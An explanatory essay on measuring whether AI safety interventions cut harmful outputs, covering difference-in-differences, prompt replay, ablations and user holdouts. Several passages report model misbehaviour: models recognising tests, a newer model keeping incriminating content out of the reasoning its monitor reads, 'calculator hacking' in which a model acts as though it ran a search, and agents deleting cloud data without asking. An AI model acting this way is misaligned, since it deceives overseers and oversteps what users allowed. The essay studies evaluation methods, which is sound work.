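# Difference-in-differences with repeated cross-sections: did a safety intervention reduce harmful model outputs across releases?

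## What is being estimated, and the two-by-two comparison

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a treatment when nobody ran an experiment. It takes the change over time in a group that received the treatment and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that did not. The physicians Ignaz Semmelweis and John Snow reasoned this way in the 1840s and 1850s. According to *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), social scientists now use it more than any other research design when they want to measure cause and effect. The treatment they study is often a law or a public program.

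Suppose a developer adds a safety measure, ships a new AI language model, and finds that it gives harmful answers less often than the old one did. The goal is to estimate how much of the fall the measure caused. The safety measure is the treatment, or *intervention*, and may be a change to training, a filter on outputs or a new company policy. A *release* is one shipped version of a developer's model. The *harmful-output rate* is the share of tested responses that a human or machine grader labels harmful. Researchers usually call it the attack success rate when the prompts are adversarial.

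No published study appears to have fully applied difference-in-differences to a safety intervention across releases. Developers mostly publish before-and-after comparisons, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI estimated that, for live traffic involving difficult mental health conversations, an update reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65%. It also tested the old and new models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The share of compliant responses rose from 27% to 92%, so the failing share fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%.

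The two figures, 65% and 89%, are compatible because they are averages over different prompts. A harmful-output rate also depends on which of many possible responses the model happens to produce. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries a harmful output appears only after 10,000 or more samples. Definitions of harm vary too. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the share of queries that the model answered when it should have refused, which is a narrower measure than OpenAI's test of compliance with a written standard. A comparison between developers has to apply one definition to all of them.

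### The missing counterfactual

Suppose a developer ships a release with the intervention built in. An evaluator can measure how often that release produces harmful outputs. To know the intervention's effect, the evaluator would also need the rate for the same release without the intervention, in the same period and on the same prompts. Developers don't ordinarily ship that version, so its rate is a counterfactual.

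Statisticians write this down with potential outcomes. Take one prompt and the response to it as the unit of observation, and let $Y$ equal 1 if the grader labels the response harmful and 0 if not, so that the average of $Y$ is the harmful-output rate. Let $D=1$ for the developer that adopts the intervention and $D=0$ for the one that does not. Let $T=0$ for an observation from the period before adoption and $T=1$ for one from the period after. Each observation has two potential outcomes in period $t$: $Y_t(1)$ with the intervention and $Y_t(0)$ without it. The quantity that difference-in-differences aims at is the *effect on the treated*, which Sant'Anna and Xu (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, write for separately sampled data as

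$$\text{ATT} = E[Y_1(1)\mid D=1,T=1] - E[Y_1(0)\mid D=1,T=1].$$

The first term is the measured rate of the new release. The second is the counterfactual, which every method for answering the question has to estimate. The definition covers only the measure's effect on the outputs of the developer that adopted it, in the later period. The effect for a competitor could differ, for example because the competitor had fewer harmful outputs to prevent.

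### Four numbers and three answers

Developers A and B are invented, and so are their rates. A adds a safety intervention between two periods and B does not.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (treated) | 12% | 7% | −5 points |
| Developer B (untreated) | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Gap, A minus B | +2 points | −1 point | −3 points |

The before-after comparison for A gives −5 points. Anything permanently different about A, such as its customers or its general policy on refusals, cancels out because it is present in both periods. But the estimate still includes the effects of other changes between the periods, such as better training methods across the industry or a change in what people ask. Reading −5 as the effect of the intervention requires assuming that A's rate would otherwise have stayed at 12%, which is hard to believe because B's rate also fell.

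One could instead compare the two developers only in the later period, which gives −1 point. This comparison removes whatever affected both developers equally in that period, but it leaves in the standing difference between them, and A started out 2 points worse. The effect is −1 point only if A would have matched B's 8% without the intervention.

Difference-in-differences uses all four numbers:

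$$(7-12)-(8-10) = -3 \text{ points}.$$

Difference-in-differences adds B's change of −2 points to A's earlier rate of 12%, which gives a counterfactual rate of 10% for A. A's measured rate of 7% is 3 points lower. The subtraction removes the lasting gap between the developers and the change they shared. It does not remove the effect of anything that happened only to A over the same months, whether or not it was related to safety.

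*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple model under which difference-in-differences works. The untreated outcome is the sum of a fixed level for each unit, a shift shared by all units in each period, and noise unrelated to which units are treated. Under this model, the method works even if a developer adopts a safety measure because its rate of harmful outputs is habitually high, since the developer's fixed level cancels when the earlier rate is subtracted from the later one.

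An average also needs weights, and the choice of weights can change the estimate. In the same guide, Baker and colleagues work through the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. When counties are weighted equally, deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 9.3 in the states that expanded and by 9.1 in the states that did not, for an estimated effect of about 0.1. When counties are weighted by population, the rises were 3.7 and 6.3, for an estimate of −2.6. Both weightings are valid, but the first gives the effect for the average county and the second for the average adult. An evaluator of language models must likewise decide whether to weight each type of harm equally or by how often users raise it.

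### The same prompts or fresh ones

A *panel* is a dataset in which the same items appear in every period. *Repeated cross-sections* are fresh samples, one for each period, with no item followed over time. *Study of active neighborhoods in Detroit (StAND)*, a protocol for research on park restoration, includes repeated cross-sections as a fallback in case too many participants drop out. The researchers would draw an independent sample at each date, and a person from the first sample would reappear only by chance.

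A fixed test set is a panel of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), lists the scores of six models on one set of hard conversations. In its main self-harm category, 84.4% of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses were not graded unsafe, compared with 93.7% for its June update, so the harmful-output rate fell from 15.6% to 6.3%. The scores form a panel only within one card, because OpenAI warns that datasets, graders and policies change and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable.

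Live traffic is a series of repeated cross-sections. The messages a chatbot receives in September differ from those it received in March, and many come from different people. Difference-in-differences is still possible because it needs only four averages, not links between individual observations (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025, *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs*). A simple regression gives the same estimate. If the sampled population differs between periods, however, there is no longer a single effect on the treated. The usual choice is the effect on units sampled in the later period, which for a language model are the prompts the new release received.

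### What has to be true

The −3 points equal the effect on the treated only under certain assumptions. The central one is *parallel trends*, meaning that without the intervention, the average rates of A and B would have changed by the same amount.

$$E[Y_1(0)\mid D=1,T=1]-E[Y_0(0)\mid D=1,T=0]$$
$$=E[Y_1(0)\mid D=0,T=1]-E[Y_0(0)\mid D=0,T=0]$$

The first term is the counterfactual again, so evidence for the equation can only be indirect. The assumption also depends on whether parallel movement is measured in percentage points or in proportions, because the two versions cannot both hold when the starting rates differ and the rates change. B's rate fell by 2 points, which is a fifth of its starting value. If A's rate would also have fallen by a fifth, the counterfactual is 9.6% and the effect is −2.6 points.

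The method also assumes *no anticipation*, meaning that the intervention had no effect before its official start:

$$E[Y_0(1)\mid D=1,T=0]=E[Y_0(0)\mid D=1,T=0].$$

*Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) separates the decision to adopt a policy from its implementation, a distinction that is useful for software companies. If A's decision led its staff to tighten the old release early, that release might score 12% instead of 13%. If A and B would have moved in parallel without the decision, A's counterfactual is 11% and the true effect is −4. The formula still gives −3, because part of the improvement is already in the "before" figure. A similar error can arise from how model versions are recorded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its comparison values for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones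 it first launched. If an earlier model has since received the safeguard, its score is no longer a valid "before" figure.

*No spillover* means that one unit's outcome does not depend on whether another unit is treated. With $d_i$ for the treatment status of unit $i$,

$$Y_i(d_1,\dots,d_n)=Y_i(d_i).$$

The assumption that A's intervention doesn't affect B is easy to doubt when both are AI developers. If B copied part of A's method and this caused 1 percentage point of B's fall, B's change without the copying would have been −1 point. A's counterfactual rate would then be 11%, and the estimate of −3 points would understate the true effect of −4. The estimate can also overstate the effect, because users whom A's model refuses may take their requests to B and raise B's rate.

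The last assumption is a *stable prompt mix*. Let $X$ stand for the kind of prompt: its topic, its language, whether it is adversarial. The condition is

$$(D,X)\perp T,$$

which means that the proportions of each kind of prompt at each developer are the same in both periods. Sant'Anna and Xu observe that methods for repeated cross-sections commonly impose it. A fixed test set meets it by construction. Live traffic may not, and a shift in what users ask can then pass for a change in the model.

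### A release is a bundle

The definition of the treatment also matters, because developers rarely ship a safety measure alone. The ChatGPT update of October 2025 also expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists new training against adversarial prompts, changes to the pre-training data and to the grading used in reinforcement learning, monitoring for misaligned behavior, and a more conservative refusal boundary for users flagged as high risk. The model was also far more capable than its predecessor.

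The effect of a release and the effect of an intervention are therefore different quantities. Write $R$ for the harmful-output rate on a given set of prompts, and label each model by whether the rest of it is old or new and whether it has the intervention:

$$\underbrace{R(\text{new, with})-R(\text{old, without})}_{\text{release effect}}$$
$$=\underbrace{R(\text{new, with})-R(\text{new, without})}_{\text{intervention effect}}+\underbrace{R(\text{new, without})-R(\text{old, without})}_{\text{everything else}}$$

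If A's figures came from a fixed test set, its −5 points would be the release effect. Difference-in-differences splits this into −3 for the intervention and −2 for everything else, using B's change as the −2. That is reasonable for improvements that both companies made. But if A also cleaned up its pre-training data that season and B did nothing comparable, the −3 includes the benefit of the cleaning. The method therefore estimates the effect of everything A did that B didn't.

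*Strengthening tobacco control research* describes the same difficulty in public health, where tobacco policies tend to be introduced together, so each confounds the estimated effect of the others. It notes that one recent approach evaluates clusters of policies instead. An AI evaluator can likewise report the effect of a whole safety package. This is a legitimate estimate, but it gives a developer little help in deciding which part of the package to keep.

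The evaluator also has to measure outputs at a stage the intervention can affect. OpenAI runs the fixed tests in its GPT-5.6 card on the model without system-level safeguards. In the sexual content category, the harmful-output rate rose from 3.0% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant to 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it applies an additional system-level safeguard against such content in production, but these scores don't include that safeguard's effect on what users see.

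Evaluators can estimate the missing counterfactual in three main ways. They can run the same prompts on every release, assign the intervention at random in an experiment, or, if they have only separate samples from each period, use difference-in-differences with an untreated comparison group.

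## The case for running the same prompts on every release

An evaluator can prevent changes in the prompts from affecting the comparison by running the same prompts on the old and new releases. If one grader labels both sets of responses, the difference between the two rates of harmful responses is the effect of the release on those prompts. Social scientists can rarely make such a clean comparison, because a person who takes a survey twice may remember the first round, and by the second has aged and perhaps changed jobs. A language model with fixed weights and no memory feature carries nothing from one conversation into the next, so an evaluator can ask it the same question in March and in September, or a thousand times in one afternoon.

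Let $r_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $r_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the probabilities that each release responds harmfully to prompt $x$, and let $P$ be the collection of prompts. The paired comparison estimates

$$\Delta(P)=E_{x\sim P}\left[r_{\text{new}}(x)-r_{\text{old}}(x)\right].$$

Both releases receive the same prompts, so the mix of prompts cannot by itself produce a difference in their rates of harmful output. The evaluator also needs no untreated developer and no assumption about trends, because anyone with access to the old release can run it on these prompts and see how it responds.

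Pairing reduces noise as well. If $Y_{\text{new}}$ and $Y_{\text{old}}$ are the graded responses to the same prompt, then

$$\text{Var}(Y_{\text{new}}-Y_{\text{old}})=\text{Var}(Y_{\text{new}})+\text{Var}(Y_{\text{old}})-2\,\text{Cov}(Y_{\text{new}},Y_{\text{old}}).$$

When the same prompts tend to produce harmful outputs in both releases, the covariance between the two releases' results is positive, and the estimate is more precise than one from two separate samples of the same size. The gain is small if harmful outputs are rare and mostly come from different prompts in each release.

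In an early comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the answers had changed a great deal.

### Replaying real conversations

People who write a test set can include only the prompts they think of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid this limit by taking prompts from ChatGPT users. Their method, deployment simulation, is a form of *replay*, in which a new model answers conversations recorded with an old one.

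1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each category of misbehavior, and use the share of responses that the grader flags as the forecast.
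5. After the release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

Besides forecasting the new model's rate in simulation, the evaluator has the old model regenerate responses to its own recorded conversations. The original responses are on file, but the evaluator needs a simulated baseline because the simulated setting never quite matches the product. The graders flagged 70.4 responses per 100,000 as harassment in GPT-5.1's real traffic, but only 34.2 in the simulation of GPT-5.1 and 29.2 in the simulation of GPT-5.2. Comparing GPT-5.2's simulated rate with GPT-5.1's real one would give a fall of 59%. The two simulated rates give a fall of 15%, which is much closer to the 20% fall in real traffic after GPT-5.2 was released. Comparing one simulation with another removes whatever error they share, much as difference-in-differences removes a shared trend.

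Replay also makes it harder for models to detect that they are being tested. Models often detect handwritten tests, and a newer model may do so more often than an older one, in which case identical prompts no longer guarantee identical conditions. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the material in every conventional test suite.

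Running the same prompts on every release also avoids a problem with raw traffic. When the researchers tracked ChatGPT's weekly rates of misbehavior, the typical category varied more during the life of one release than between one release and the next. Some of that variation came from product changes, such as new system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), rather than from users. Anyone comparing live traffic before and after a release can easily mistake either kind of variation for the release's effect.

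### How the forecasts have done

Williams and colleagues checked the simulation method against about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and anything with a file attached. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three changes of release, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had provoked bad responses in the past, got it right in 7. Simulation missed badly in the remaining case, predicting that sexual content would fall from 56 to 38 responses per 100,000 with GPT-5.2, when in real traffic it rose from 53 to 89.

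Predicting the size of a rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed forecasts for 20 categories before they looked at the real results. On average, these were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release, although they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

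These results are a somewhat unfair test of replay as a way to measure a release's effect. Measuring the effect requires getting only the difference between two simulated rates right, on prompts the evaluator already has, while a forecast has to get the level right on a future month's prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares two simulations. It was published in July, a month before the update described earlier. OpenAI had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 answer conversations recorded with GPT-5.5. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with two significant changes. Disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. To check realism, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its real ones, which differed by a factor of 1.2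 in the median category.

Neither change is certain. OpenAI identified them with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models had the same true rate. It counted a change as significant if that probability was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten independent categories and no real differences, that rule would produce one false alarm on average. Detecting changes in rates this low also requires very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% at that threshold, an evaluator would need about 185,000 responses from each model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate its experiments could detect at about one case in 200,000 messages, which is too high to detect catastrophic but very rare failures.

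For GPT-6, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra complete the last turn. Another language model simulated the tools so that nothing could damage a live system. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's, a drop of 53%. If the two models were equally prone to it, each would usually get between 43 and 64 of those 107 flags, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. On a similar set of 50,319 tasks, the smaller GPT-6 Sol had 42 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66, a difference only just outside the range expected by chance.

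Astra's advantage may still be smaller than it looks. In 9.6% of the tasks, its written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed this awareness, the gap grew slightly, to 57%. This suggests that the suspicions Astra wrote down don't explain its advantage, but it doesn't rule out an effect from suspicions it left out. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning to judge misbehavior, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Astra could therefore have fewer flags partly because its misbehavior was harder to detect.

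### The mental health update of October 2025

The evidence for the October 2025 update to ChatGPT was less tightly controlled than a replay of the same prompts. OpenAI reported nine figures, from three comparisons in each of three areas, including the 65% and 89% given earlier. The table gives the relative fall in responses that did not meet OpenAI's standards.

| Conversations about | Live traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Hard test set, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
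|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

In the first row, the update looks more than twice as effective in one column as in another, partly because the baselines differ. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns use an earlier version of GPT-5 as the baseline. If that version handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o did, the improvement over it would be larger.

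Another reason is the difference in prompts. OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, but this doesn't always make the update look better. In the self-harm row, the test set's figure is slightly below the traffic figure.

The third reason is that the graders differed. An automated grader scored the test set, while psychiatrists and psychologists rated the responses in the last column, between 507 and 677 per area. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and such disagreement tends to shrink a measured improvement. If raters mark some good responses as bad more or less at random, they inflate both models' rates of bad responses, which makes the relative fall smaller.

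None of the nine figures has a comparison group. Differences in prompts can't explain the test-set results, because both models answered the same prompts. But the lack of a comparison group is a serious problem for the live-traffic figures, because people may have brought different problems to ChatGPT in October than in August, and no one measured another company's chatbot over the same weeks.

### A release is still a bundle

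Running the same prompts on two releases measures the combined effect of everything that changed between them. To isolate the effect of one safety intervention, the evaluator has to be able to switch that intervention off.

OpenAI provides a rare example where this was possible. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on office tasks designed to tempt them into unwanted actions, such as unauthorized purchases. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. These are the shares of runs that ended badly:

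| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Suppose OpenAI had introduced the policy with Astra and published only the before and after figures, 18.8% and 3.0%. Readers would have seen a fall of 15.8 points and might well have credited the policy. The full table allows the split introduced earlier:

$$\underbrace{3.0-18.8}_{-15.8}=\underbrace{(3.0-3.4)}_{\text{policy: }-0.4}+\underbrace{(3.4-18.8)}_{\text{everything else: }-15.4}$$

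The policy had very little effect on Astra, which behaved well without it. The same policy produced a 10.8-point improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that tests a safeguard on its old model and assumes the same benefit on the new one could be badly wrong.

The policy is a piece of text, so it is trivial to remove, and an output filter is nearly as easy. But if the measure is a change to training, someone would have to train a new model to fill the missing cell of the table. Without that model, an evaluator could run the same prompts on two releases from a developer that did not adopt the measure, and subtract the change between them from the change at the developer that did. This would be difference-in-differences on a panel, and it would need the parallel trends assumption that pairing seemed to make unnecessary.

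### When the old model is gone

A paired comparison requires access to both models, but developers routinely replace old models with new ones. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two GPT-5.6 models. The developer can keep the old weights and run them at any time. An outside evaluator usually can't, and has to rely on responses saved while the model was still available.

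Saved responses work well enough for a fixed test set, as long as the evaluator grades them again alongside the new ones. They don't help with a harm that nobody thought to test for at the time. They are worse for replayed conversations, because the simulation error no longer cancels. The evaluator then compares GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate with GPT-5.1's real one, and reports 59% when the true figure was nearer 20%.

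Outsiders also lack the conversations, since labs usually cannot share private chats with independent researchers, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The estimated rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to notice a large change in safety, but could hardly use it to measure a modest one.

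### When users respond to the model

Replay freezes the users along with the prompts. Write $R_{\text{new}}(P_{\text{old}})$ for the new model's harmful-output rate on the prompts that the old model received, and so on. The change that users experience is then

$$R_{\text{new}}(P_{\text{new}})-R_{\text{old}}(P_{\text{old}})$$
$$=\underbrace{R_{\text{new}}(P_{\text{old}})-R_{\text{old}}(P_{\text{old}})}_{\text{replay}}+\underbrace{R_{\text{new}}(P_{\text{new}})-R_{\text{new}}(P_{\text{old}})}_{\text{new prompts}}.$$

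If a stricter model leads people to rephrase a request until they get what they want, the last term is positive and replay overstates the benefit. Replay can also understate the benefit. Suppose a conversation turns dark at the tenth message because the old model encouraged the user at the third. A safer model might have calmed the user early on, and the user would then never have sent the tenth message. Replay still gives the new model that message, preceded by the old model's replies.

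Williams and colleagues offer a partial answer to how much a change in prompts matters. After GPT-5.4's release, they ran the model on conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 and on conversations recorded with GPT-5.4. The difference between the two rates measures the effect of the change in prompts. They concluded that with a perfect simulation, the largest forecasting error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. In early trials, simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

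A factor of 2.5 is small compared with the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, most of which came from flaws in the simulation. But it is larger than either of the changes that OpenAI singled out for GPT-5.6, and it comes from consecutive models in a single product line, which people used in much the same way. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities. A safety measure that visibly changes how often the model refuses could plausibly alter users' behavior more than an ordinary update does.

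### When the prompts leak, or were chosen for failure

A fixed set of prompts is a fair test only while the developer keeps it out of training. If the new model was trained on the test prompts or similar ones, its score will improve more than its behavior elsewhere. Pairing doesn't correct for this, because the old model didn't have the same training. Any developer can train on a public collection such as WildChat. OpenAI's replays use private conversations, but they come from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. Those conversations could also be used for training, so the company has to keep the ones it replays out of the training data.

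OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a fixed set of adversarial prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. In the high-risk biology category, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had contributed nothing to Astra's training data. OpenAI gives only the combined rate, but even if all of Astra's failures fell in that half, it would have refused about 94.6% of the prompts there. This limits how much training on similar prompts could have helped.

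Leakage therefore explains little of that gap, but selection may explain more. The attackers were targeting earlier models, so low scores for those models were built into the test, as OpenAI points out. The same bias can arise without attackers. If two equally safe models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and a test is built from the old model's failures, the old model scores zero and the new one passes 90% of the time. OpenAI builds its hard test sets around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so some of the rise from 27% to 92% in the mental health test could come from selection. Developers also retire test sets once new models score too well on them, which breaks the series and starts the selection again.

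The choice of prompts can determine whether a release looks better or worse. In August 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long, deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm with simulated users. The share of unsafe responses was 9.9%, up from 3.3% for the model it was replacing, a statistically significant increase. In an experiment with live users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

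## The case for controlled experiments

Comparing two releases on the same prompts doesn't reveal which of the changes between them made the difference. Experimenters argue that the researcher has to control which models or users get the intervention. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of how AI affects people, describes random assignment as "the only credible method" for estimating the causal effect of making AI available. The argument carries over to safety measures. Let $Z=1$ for users who get the measure and $Z=0$ for those who don't. If the researcher sets $Z$ at random, it is independent of both potential outcomes, and

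$$E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)].$$

The two groups use the same release in the same weeks, so a shift in what people ask or a general improvement in the model affects both equally. The researcher doesn't have to assume anything about trends at other companies. However, someone has to build or serve a version without the safeguard.

### Training a model with and without the measure

If the intervention is a change to training, the experiment is an *ablation*, in which the developer leaves out that change and keeps the rest of the training the same.

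1. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights partway through training.
2. Write two training recipes that differ only in the safety measure.
3. Train several models from the checkpoint with each recipe, changing the random seed each time. The seed determines chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.
4. Run all the models on the same prompts, and have a grader label the responses without knowing which recipe produced them.
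5. Average the harmful-output rates for each recipe and subtract.

The second step is hard because a model that skips the safety training also gets less training overall. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses this problem in experiments on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. All but one of its harmful training sets had a matched control with the same prompts, subject and format, but different responses. The controls had almost no effect overall, while the harmful sets raised the misbehavior score by an average of 0.229 more than their controls did. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on those subjects was itself the cause of the misbehavior.

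The third step matters because two models can differ by luck. Even a single model's score is unstable: *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a test of 100 adversarial prompts with five random seeds for the attacks and responses, and found that the share of safe responses had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points. More prompts would reduce that noise, but they can't remove differences that arise in training. With $K$ models per recipe and $n$ independent responses from each, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

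$$\frac{2}{K}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right),$$

where $p$ is the harmful-output rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models' true rates across training seeds. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.02 percentage points and the measure lowers the rate by 0.03 points. With one model per recipe, the standard error is at least 0.028 points however many responses the developer collects. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would take at least seven models per recipe, which is affordable for a small model and very expensive for a flagship.

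*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports both a release comparison and an ablation. The release comparison is between o3, which OpenAI trained to either comply with a request or refuse it, and GPT-5, which was trained with "safe-completion" training that rewards the most helpful answer within the safety policy. For the ablation, the researchers trained two models in a setup like that of the smaller o4-mini, changing only the type of safety training. They tested all four models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each, and had people rate responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. A set of 620 prompts covered biological risks.

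| | Ablation: only the safety training differs | Releases: o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with unclear intent | Safer | 9 points safer |
| Malicious prompts | About the same | 10 points safer |
| Biological risk prompts | About the same | Substantially safer |
| Share that human raters judged unsafe | 13% to 10% | 15% to 10% |

The last column shows a 10-point gain on malicious prompts, but the ablation found no such gain from the new safety training. Something else in GPT-5 may have been responsible, since the two releases also differed in architecture, training data and general ability. Or the new training may work better on a stronger model, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. Testing a version of GPT-5 with the old refusal training would help decide between these explanations. The ablation also had only one model of each type, so chance differences in training could account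 for some of its results.

A matched pair of models is also useful for finding side effects. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose differences between an original model and its modified version. A second language model then tried to use each proposed difference to identify which of the pair had written unseen responses. A developer could use this method to check whether a safety measure had changed the model's behavior on harmless requests.

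### Withholding a safeguard from some users

A developer can test a filter or a product feature without training anything. It turns the feature or filter off for a random share of users, called the *holdout*. The developer should normally assign whole accounts, because a blocked response early in a conversation affects what the user types next. It might put 1% of accounts in the holdout and keep everyone on the same release. After a few weeks, it samples responses from both groups and gives them to graders who don't know which group they came from.

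The developer then compares the groups as assigned, even if some holdout users got the filter through a second account. Users who do this probably differ from those who don't, so moving them to the other group would undo the randomization.

Unlike replay, a holdout captures how users react to the safeguard, so it estimates the filter's effect on what they actually receive.

### OpenAI's test of safety summaries

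A message that looks harmless on its own may look dangerous when read with what the user wrote last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, a feature for such cases. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them if a serious safety concern arises.

OpenAI tested the summaries on simulated high-risk situations spanning several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe-response performance improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. In a separate test on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries did little damage to ordinary use.

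The preference test is the cleaner of the two. OpenAI attributes the 52% and 39% to "these updates", which included both the summaries and training ChatGPT to use them. It also gives no starting rates, and the reduction in harmful outputs depends on them. If the 52% is a relative gain, safe responses might have risen from 50% to 76%, which would cut the harmful-output rate by about half, or from 20% to 30.4%, which would cut it by only 13%. Evaluators gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations, but these scores don't measure how often the final responses were safe.

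OpenAI ran all these tests internally, and it designed the high-risk conversations to be difficult. A random holdout of real users would measure the feature's effect in practice, but it would need far more data because dangerous conversations are rare.

### How many responses an experiment needs

Suppose that 0.10% of responses are harmful without a filter and that the filter reduces this to 0.07%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The number of independent responses needed in each group is

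$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_0-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_0=0.0010$ and $p_1=0.0007$ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. This gives about 148,000. In samples of that size, the developer would expect 148 harmful responses without the filter and 104 with it, so the result depends on a difference of only 44 responses. For a fall from 10% to 7%, as on a test set of difficult prompts, about 1,350 responses per group would be enough.

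The required sample is often larger. For new causal claims, the 2026 guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, although they allow a looser one for very large preregistered studies. At 0.5%, the developer needs about 251,000 responses per group. The requirement also grows when users contribute several responses each, because responses from one user tend to resemble each other. With ten responses per user and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the original 148,000 at the 5% threshold is multiplied by $1+9\times0.05=1.45$, giving about 215,000.

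With almost unlimited data from protected users, the holdout could shrink to about 87,000 independent responses at the 5% threshold. Holdout users would then receive about 26 harmful responses that the filter would have prevented, compared with 44 in the equal design. A large developer can easily collect this many responses, so the main obstacle is the harm to holdout users.

### When an experiment is worth running

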